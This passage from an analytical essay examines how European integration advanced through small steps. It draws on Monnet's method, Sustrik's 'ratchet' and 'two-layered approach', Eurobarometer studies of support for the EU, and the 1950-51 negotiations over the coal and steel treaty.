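The largest expansion, the Common Market, did not follow the pattern either. The six states agreed on it in 1957, and it covered the whole economy rather than growing out of coal and steel one sector at a time. According to Monnet's colleague Max Kohnstamm, Monnet had no confidence in the project until October 1956, when he learned that Adenauer fully supported it and that the French might accept it. He had put his hopes in a separate community for atomic energy, the next little step. The ECSC probably made the Common Market easier to agree on by giving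 the six governments some practice in working together.

### The ratchet

Integration could also have gone backwards. In *EU explained in 10 minutes* (October 2025), Sustrik speculates about why it seldom has, comparing the process to a ratchet. Supporters of the EU are mostly officials and policy-makers, who deal in small changes every day. Opponents tend to have one big idea, national sovereignty, and consider small changes beneath them.

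Sustrik's main example is the European Parliament, which began in 1952 as a powerless assembly. It gained the right to reject the budget in 1975, direct elections in 1979, the right to propose amendments in 1986 and a veto over legislation in 1997. Hardly anyone campaigns to reverse these steps one by one. Sustrik writes that the British came to the Brexit talks with the grand idea of reclaiming sovereignty, while the EU brought technical files on matters such as the sausage trade with Northern Ireland.

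Opponents of giving up sovereignty can evidently use the method too. In another of Sustrik's examples, Slovakia recently changed its constitution to put national law above EU law in "cultural and ethical matters", which is also a limited step in a chosen area.

There may also be a simpler explanation for why movement away from the EU comes in sudden leaps. Changing the EU's treaties requires the consent of every member state, so a single government can stop the others from handing over more power or taking it back. The only thing a dissatisfied member can do alone is leave. Monnet wanted it to be hard to go back. Su considers the most distinctive part of his federalism to be that states could limit the powers they delegated but could not revoke them afterwards.

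### What the surveys show

Spillover and the ratchet explain how integration can advance, but not whether voters come to like it. *Monnet's Error?*, a 2016 study by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, tested whether integration makes people want more of it. The study used data from 1973 to 2012 from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's twice-yearly survey, for the fifteen countries that had joined by 1995. Its main measure was the share of people who called their country's membership a good thing, based on about 1.18 million answers.

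The results up to 1991 favour Monnet. Support rose, most of all in the sceptical north and in Greece. It peaked in late 1991 at over 80 per cent in southern Europe, 61 per cent in a central group that included France and Germany, and 59 per cent in the north. In 1992 governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, which committed them to a single currency, and support fell for about five years. In the last survey it was 44 per cent in the south, 60 per cent in the centre and 53 per cent in the north.

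Guiso and colleagues conclude that support dropped every time the European project moved forward and never recovered, but their figures are more mixed. The central countries finished one point below their peak. Allowing for lasting differences between countries, average support was 2.0 percentage points lower from 1992 onwards, and another 3.3 points lower from 2004, when ten countries joined, most of them from eastern Europe.

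They then added unemployment, government borrowing costs and a separate effect for the south after 2004. The general drop after 2004 disappeared, while the south showed a drop of 13 points. The Maastricht effect shrank to 1.6 points and was only weakly significant. These averages understate the fall from the 1991 peak because they compare the later years with the whole earlier period, including the years before support rose. Even so, the declines look more like a loss of earlier gains than a collapse.

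To explain the drop after Maastricht, the researchers compared surveys from March 1992 and March 1993. Eurobarometer interviews different people each time, so they grouped respondents by age, sex, nationality, education and job, and followed 1,954 groups. If one group's support for the single market fell by ten points more than another's, its support for membership typically fell by almost three points more. For support for a single currency or a European government, the same difference went with a fall in support for membership about half as large.

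This links the drop to people's views of integration but doesn't show what changed those views. Britain and Italy had to leave the European exchange-rate system in September 1992, and people angry about the economy may have rated everything European lower at the same time.

The findings weaken the case for little steps less than the study's title suggests. Maastricht was a big step, and a believer in little steps would expect a backlash against it. Guiso and colleagues offer a more worrying interpretation, in which early successes gave leaders enough support to take a step that voters resented once they understood the consequences. If that is right, the method works at first, but its success then leads people to abandon it.

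The survey answers about the euro are more directly relevant to the ratchet. Southern Europeans' trust in the European Central Bank fell from 64 per cent in 2008 to 24 per cent in 2013, but their support for the euro stayed at around 60 per cent. In Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which had kept their own currencies, support for the euro fell from 61 to 43 per cent. One possible reason is that people who already used the euro feared the consequences of leaving. That ratchet would be harsher than Sustrik's, because it would hold even if opponents took a close interest in the details.

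### Does the method deceive voters?

Guiso and colleagues also object to the method in principle. They argue that it requires some deception, because voters who wanted full integration would not need to approach it by stages, and voters who opposed it would reject the first stage if they could see where it led. Their best evidence is a remark by Romano Prodi, the former Italian prime minister who later led the European Commission. He said that the euro would oblige the EU to adopt new economic policy tools that were politically impossible to propose at the time, and that a crisis would one day create them.

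The founders, however, announced their aim at the start. The Schuman Declaration called the coal and steel pool a first step towards a European federation. Two weeks later the New Zealand newspaper the Press, in *Germany's Role in Europe* (1950), reported that Adenauer had called it a great step towards a "Federated Europe". Sustrik similarly writes that people widely understood the loss of sovereignty at the time, and that Britain declined to join for exactly that reason.

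The objection also leaves out undecided voters. Someone who is unsure about a federation can sensibly agree to a trial in one industry, and there is nothing deceptive about that as long as the trial can be stopped. But Monnet didn't want states to be able to take powers back, and leaving the euro would be extremely expensive. The reply therefore works well for coal and steel, where the area was narrow, the aim was public and six parliaments approved the treaty, but badly for the euro if its designers expected it to force further steps that they could not openly propose.

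Su defends Monnet against the related charge of elitism by noting that his Action Committee called for direct elections to the European Parliament from 1964, and that the popular movements of the time had failed to get integration started. But the second point is about effectiveness, and a method can be effective without giving voters much say.

### Pragmatic federalism

Draghi's "pragmatic federalism" avoids the veto dilemma by letting willing countries go ahead without the others, which can join later but can't stop them. Draghi regards the euro as the most successful example, because nine more countries have adopted it since it began. Chatham House's *Draghi wants real decision-making power in Europe, not a federal Big Bang* (2026) compares the idea to the Schengen agreement on open borders, which five countries started outside the EU in 1985. It also quotes Draghi's admission that the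 political conditions for a true federation do not exist today.

By May he had added an answer to the charge of deception. Draghi (2026), in *Speech by Prof. Dr Mario Draghi at the Charlemagne Prize ceremony*, said that each country should join through a deliberate national choice "endorsed by its electorate", so that citizens know what their government has agreed to. This improves on how many countries adopted the euro, but it will also slow progress, and some electorates will say no.

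Draghi is optimistic about them. He reports that support for the euro is at a record high, and that nine in ten people surveyed by Eurobarometer want the EU to act with greater unity. But people can want unity without wanting to give up a veto, and Guiso and colleagues had warned that Eurobarometer avoids questions likely to produce clearly anti-European answers. Draghi also wants to apply the approach to defence, an area large enough to frighten people. Sustrik calls handing military power to the EU a political non-starter, and Chatham House doubts that European leaders will do much about Draghi's proposal.

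Buti and Messori (2026), in *Why Incremental Reform May be the EU's Only Way Forward*, would start with smaller steps. They think voters who fear losing status now see any transfer of sovereignty as another threat. Their examples include high-speed railways between capitals, new ways of financing small firms, and state aid that supports European rather than purely national investment. They would choose projects whose benefits spread to other areas and might eventually change how citizens vote, which could later lead to Draghi's federalism.

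The rise in support before 1991 gives this hope some basis. Draghi worries that weak measures can be worse than none, because an EU that keeps promising more than it delivers loses legitimacy. Buti and Messori's steps also differ from Monnet's, since the ECSC covered only two industries but could make binding decisions within them. A railway line can make the EU more popular without removing any government's veto, so someone would still have to persuade governments to give up their vetoes.

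## Agreeing on the principle first and serving the whole

Sustrik thinks the order of the talks decides whether governments give up their vetoes. In what he calls the "two-layered approach", the parties accept the principle of shared authority before they discuss any details, and a government that rejects the principle can't join the talks. Otherwise each country can trade its support for the principle against better terms on prices or quotas, until little of the principle is left. Sustrik doubts the coal and steel plan would have succeeded without this approach, even with the right area, crisis and proposer.

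### Two prisoners and their loot

He explains the danger with an altered prisoner's dilemma. The two prisoners can talk, but they also have to divide what they stole. They promise to keep silent. Then one says he did most of the work and threatens to inform unless he gets 70 per cent.

Sustrik gives no payoffs, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the loot is worth 10, and whoever informs first gets the equivalent of 6 and leaves the other with nothing. Each prisoner will then refuse any share below 6. Satisfying both would take 12, so the pact breaks, although together they would have had more by staying silent. Now suppose that informing is impossible and the loot stays buried until they agree. Any split is then better than none, so both want to settle, though they may still argue about whether it should be 5 and 5 or 7 and 3.

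Sustrik explains why the principle should come first, but not why anyone would stick to it afterwards. In the same example, if informing got a prisoner only 4, a split of 5 and 5 would hold without any promise. If informing gets him 6, a promise alone changes nothing, because a prisoner who is offered 5 still gains by breaking it. For the split to hold, something has to remove the option of informing or make it less attractive.

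### The French memorandum and the British reply

On 25 May 1950 France sent a memorandum asking Britain, Italy and the Benelux countries to endorse a statement that they were resolved to pool their coal and steel and to set up a High Authority whose decisions would bind them. West Germany had already agreed. The British government replied that if France insisted on this as a condition for joining the talks, it would "reluctantly be unable to accept".

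Chira-Pascanut (2012), in *The Schuman Plan*, a doctoral thesis on how the treaty came about, quotes the British cabinet's reasoning on 2 June that joining would commit Britain to the principle before it had heard any of the details. This was a reasonable objection. The British official Edwin Plowden had asked Monnet in London who would sit on the High Authority, whether it could close firms and how it would protect full employment, and Monnet could answer only some of these questions. In *Uniting Men*, an extract from his memoirs, Monnet recalls thinking that the purpose of the negotiations was to work out these practical consequences.

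Monnet could be firm because he didn't need Britain. Stafford Cripps, the chancellor of the exchequer, asked him whether France would go ahead with Germany but without Britain, and Monnet said yes. Schuman told journalists that two countries would be enough. Chira-Pascanut thinks Monnet probably knew from Acheson that Britain would refuse, and designed the plan so it could work without the British. If so, the condition served mainly to keep out a government that would have attacked the principle from inside the talks. Sustrik acknowledges the drawback, which was that Britain didn't join.

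But the condition did not keep out everyone with doubts. The Dutch government accepted the principle on 31 May but sent a separate note the same day, reserving the right to reconsider if the principle proved impossible to apply. France admitted the Dutch anyway. The Dutch had much the same worry as the British, but they joined in the hope of changing the plan during the talks. François Vinck, a member of the Belgian delegation, told the British in September that Belgium would probably have refused too if it had known in advance what was in Monnet's first working document. The Schuman Declaration was only about a page long, and it was easier to accept because governments didn't yet know what it would involve.

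### The Council of Ministers

The talks opened in Paris on 20 June 1950, and two days later Monnet told the French delegation about a clear disagreement with the Dutch. Their chief delegate, Dirk Spierenburg, thought it dangerous to give such large powers to a body of technicians. His government set wages according to the cost of living and feared that the High Authority would interfere with its policy. Monnet agreed early on that the High Authority would stay out of wages in general.

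The Benelux countries also had reasons to want a strong High Authority. Europeana's online exhibition *The Schuman plan* explains that they feared domination by France and Germany and therefore called for a truly independent authority. They wanted it to be independent of the two large states but still subject to control by governments, so Spierenburg, with Belgian support, proposed a council of ministers.

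Monnet first offered regular meetings, perhaps every three months, at which the High Authority would tell ministers about its plans and hear their views. Spierenburg threatened to leave the conference, and Monnet gave in. His threat resembles the one in Sustrik's story about the loot, and Spierenburg made it after his government had accepted the principle.

On 20 July the Dutch also asked that the Council be able to give the High Authority instructions on matters that affected national policy, and to extend its own powers by unanimous vote. This time Monnet refused, with German support, and reminded Spierenburg that the purpose of the talks was to merge sovereignty. The negotiators agreed that the ministers would not command the High Authority and that only a change to the treaty could give them more power. CVCE's *Negotiations on the ECSC Treaty* (1997) adds that the Benelux delegates insisted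 on a treaty that spelled out the High Authority's powers and granted them for a fixed period. The negotiators also added a parliamentary assembly and drew up proposals for a court to settle disputes.

Chira-Pascanut considers the Council a major change to the plan and a defeat for Monnet. Acheson worried in December that ministers would use it to bargain for national advantage, and in January 1951 the Dutch government concluded that it had got most of what it wanted. But the High Authority could still make binding decisions. Also in January, industrial federations from the six countries complained that the draft treaty gave the Authority control over the fate of every coal and steel company. The federations were not neutral, but their complaint suggests that the Authority had real power.

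Governments still watered down the principle after committing to it, although Sustrik suggests that prior commitment should have prevented this. But the commitment let Monnet hold them to the principle when they went too far. In July he could tell Spierenburg that the Dutch were reopening a question they had already settled. He could not have said this if the powers of the High Authority had been one item on an open agenda.

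### Why nobody walked out

Nothing legally bound the six governments until they ratified the treaty, and the dispute over cartels showed how little their initial agreement guaranteed. In October 1950 Monnet proposed to outlaw agreements between companies to control the coal and steel market. The West German government wanted to keep the agency that sold all the coal from the Ruhr, and to let steel companies go on owning coal mines. By then the Korean War and the demand for German soldiers had strengthened its bargaining position and made cooperation less attractive. An American diplomat in Paris reported that some interest groups in West Germany now expected to gain equality without accepting the plan's obligations.

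Adenauer threatened to recall his delegation. In December Monnet threatened to abandon the conference, and in February he issued an ultimatum. Yet all six delegations initialled the treaty on 19 March 1951, and their governments signed it on 18 April.

One reason is that leaving would not have brought back the old situation. France and Germany were prepared to go ahead alone, and their neighbours would have found it hard to stay outside. In Luxembourg, for example, steel made up 80 to 85 per cent of industrial output, and the country exported 97 per cent of what it produced and imported all its coke. The West Germans also had a poor alternative, because rejecting the treaty would have left the Ruhr companies under an existing Allied occupation law for breaking them up. From late December, McCloy led the discussions with the Germans himself.

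France stayed committed for a less admirable reason. Its cabinet as a body apparently had no say between the end of June and the middle of December, according to the historian Richard Griffiths, whom Chira-Pascanut cites. When ministers saw the draft they were openly hostile, but they never regained the initiative. Monnet, who chaired the conference and led the French delegation, tried to keep people with a direct interest out of the negotiations. In November he objected when Luxembourg brought a steel expert to a meeting of the heads of delegation. He warned Schuman that letting interested parties join the discussions would change the nature of the conference.

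Anyone who wants to copy the two-layered approach therefore needs more than a signed statement of principle. The organisers must be willing to proceed without the doubters, and the doubters must stand to lose something by staying out. Both conditions held in 1950, but a reformer usually has much less control over them than over the order of the agenda.

### Whom officials serve

The Belgian delegate, Suetens, had another reason for wanting a council of ministers. He doubted that the members of the High Authority could remain impartial, because however well governments chose them, "men are men". Sustrik raises the same problem, writing that the founders took for granted that people appointed to a European body would work for Europe as a whole, although it is far from obvious that someone will change loyalties because of a job description.

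The founders relied on formal safeguards as well as trust. Monnet (1952), in *Speech by Monsieur Jean Monnet*, told the new assembly that the High Authority was responsible only to the assembly, and that the Authority's members had solemnly promised neither to request nor to accept instructions. The Authority's money came from a levy on coal and steel production, so no government could pressure it by withholding a contribution, although governments still chose its members.

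Sustrik's first guess is that officials are loyal to those they are accountable to. Members of the US Congress need their party's nomination, so they work for the party. The Swiss parliament elects the seven members of the federal government, who need votes from several parties, so they work for the whole country. He sees the European Commission, the EU's executive, as an exception, because national governments nominate the commissioners, but the commissioners don't seem to favour their home countries.

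Sustrik's alternative explanation is that shared work turns people into a group, as in the Robbers Cave experiment. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma into two groups and had them compete until they were raiding each other's cabins. The researchers then set problems that the groups could solve only together, such as a failed water supply, and the hostility faded. Sustrik thinks Congress contradicts this, since its members also work together and stay divided, and he leaves the question open.

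Congress is a weaker counterexample than he thinks. The boys in Sherif's experiment kept fighting when they merely ate and watched films together, and made peace only when they needed each other's help. Members of Congress share a building, but each party often gains when the other fails.

The ECSC's staff were in a better position. Sustrik quotes a Swiss visitor who met Max Kohnstamm, a former member of the Dutch Resistance, at its offices in 1955. Winrich Behr, who worked opposite Kohnstamm, had served on the German staff at Stalingrad and had to bring Hitler the news of the surrender there. The visitor thought these former enemies were now closer to one another than to people who had stayed out of the war. The railway officials who spent months undoing their own freight-rate tricks are better evidence, because they acted against what their national railways had wanted. Still, people who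 disliked the idea of a European community presumably did not apply to work for it, and two colleagues can be good friends while each wants more money for their own country.

### The agriculture commissioner's home country

In *Towards the Greater Good?*, Gehring and Schneider (2018) tested whether commissioners favour their home countries. They looked at the commissioners for agriculture, who are solely responsible for a fund that makes up the largest share of the EU budget, and examined how a country's share of the whole budget changed when one of its nationals held the post.

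On average, the country's share of the budget rose by one percentage point, or 850 million euros a year. For a country that normally received 5 per cent of the budget, that would mean a fifth more money. Gehring and Schneider found no difference in trends before the appointments, which makes it less likely that countries get the post when their share is rising anyway, for example because their farmers have become more influential.

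Sustrik was therefore wrong about at least one important post, but the result does not show that all commissioners behave this way. The agriculture post is unusually tempting because one person controls a large fund that has to be divided among countries. A commissioner who has a smaller budget, or who needs colleagues' agreement for every decision, has fewer chances to help their home country.

The finding also removes the main obstacle to Sustrik's own first guess, that loyalty follows accountability. If commissioners favour the countries whose governments nominated them, the Commission is no longer an exception to that rule. This doesn't prove the rule, since commissioners might also favour their home countries out of affection, or because they know the problems of farmers there better than those of farmers elsewhere. But anyone designing a joint body should probably assume that shared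 offices will not be enough to make appointees serve the whole, and avoid giving one national appointee sole control over money that every member wants.

### From officials to citizens

Sustrik later applied the idea of shared experience to a much larger group. In November 2025, after the death of Sofia Corradi, who inspired the Erasmus student exchange programme, he wrote that nobody had paid enough attention to the programme's size. Erasmus sends 1.3 million people abroad each year, compared with about nine thousand for the American Fulbright programme. Around sixteen million have taken part, which he puts at roughly 3 per cent of Europe's population. Many students already wanted to go abroad, and Erasmus overcame their universities' reluctance to recognise courses taken elsewhere.

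He also retells a story of Corradi's that resembles the negotiations of 1950. At a meeting of French and Italian university heads in 1969, a professor from Florence wanted to examine the exchange proposal carefully and at length. Corradi explained that its real purpose was peace and urged his colleagues to approve it quickly and sort out the problems later. Sustrik believes that people who had lived through the war could agree like this because they shared an unspoken understanding, which has died with them. Britain left Erasmus during Brexit, citing the cost, and the EU excluded Switzerland after Swiss voters backed immigration quotas in 2014. Sustrik criticises both decisions. In the Swiss case, the EU used a peace project to bargain, which his two-layered approach is meant to rule out.

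The numbers show how many people have gone abroad, but don't measure whether their loyalties changed. Sustrik suspects that exchange students mostly befriend each other rather than locals, though he later admitted that his anecdotes were decades old. Students who choose to spend a year in another country were probably already more open to Europe, as were the staff of the ECSC.

In 2026 Sustrik responded to the argument that Europeans are too different to unite. He argued that Italy, Germany and Switzerland were also very diverse before they became single states. Only about a tenth of Italians could speak standard Italian. The Swiss had several languages, and their cantons ranged from rural direct democracies to one that was also a principality under the king of Prussia. Today's EU members are all democracies, and many young Europeans share a language. According to Eurobarometer figures cited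 in the discussion of his essay, 60 per cent of Slovaks aged 15 to 34 can speak English, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

Sustrik claims only that diversity is a poor argument against unification, not that unification is easy or even possible, and that claim is convincing. But Piedmont and Prussia united Italy and Germany largely through war, and the Swiss federal state of 1848 followed a civil war. These examples show that very different people can live in one state, but not how governments that are free to refuse can agree to form one, which was Monnet's problem.

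They do suggest that institutions can come before a common identity. Sustrik quotes the Italian statesman Massimo d'Azeglio, who said after unification that Italy existed and it was now necessary to make Italians.

### What Monnet said about institutions, and where

Sustrik ends the 2021 essay with Monnet's view that people cannot pass on their experience but can leave behind institutions, which last longer and can hand on what each generation has learned. He adds that new members have since brought other experiences to the EU, including life under Franco, life under communism and the wars in Yugoslavia.

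The quotation is genuine, but Sustrik wrongly places it at the first meeting of the European Council, which did not exist until the 1970s. Monnet said it in Strasbourg on 11 September 1952, at the opening session of the ECSC's Common Assembly. The mistake may have arisen because the Assembly was meeting in the hall used by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that Sustrik warns his readers not to confuse with the European Council.

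Monnet was in fact speaking to the parliamentarians who supervised the High Authority, one month after it had started work, and not to heads of government, who could have overruled him. He told them that the new institutions were still weak and fragile, and needed protection from "our tendency to reach short-run compromises". The ECSC outlived Monnet by twenty-three years, until its fifty-year treaty expired in 2002.
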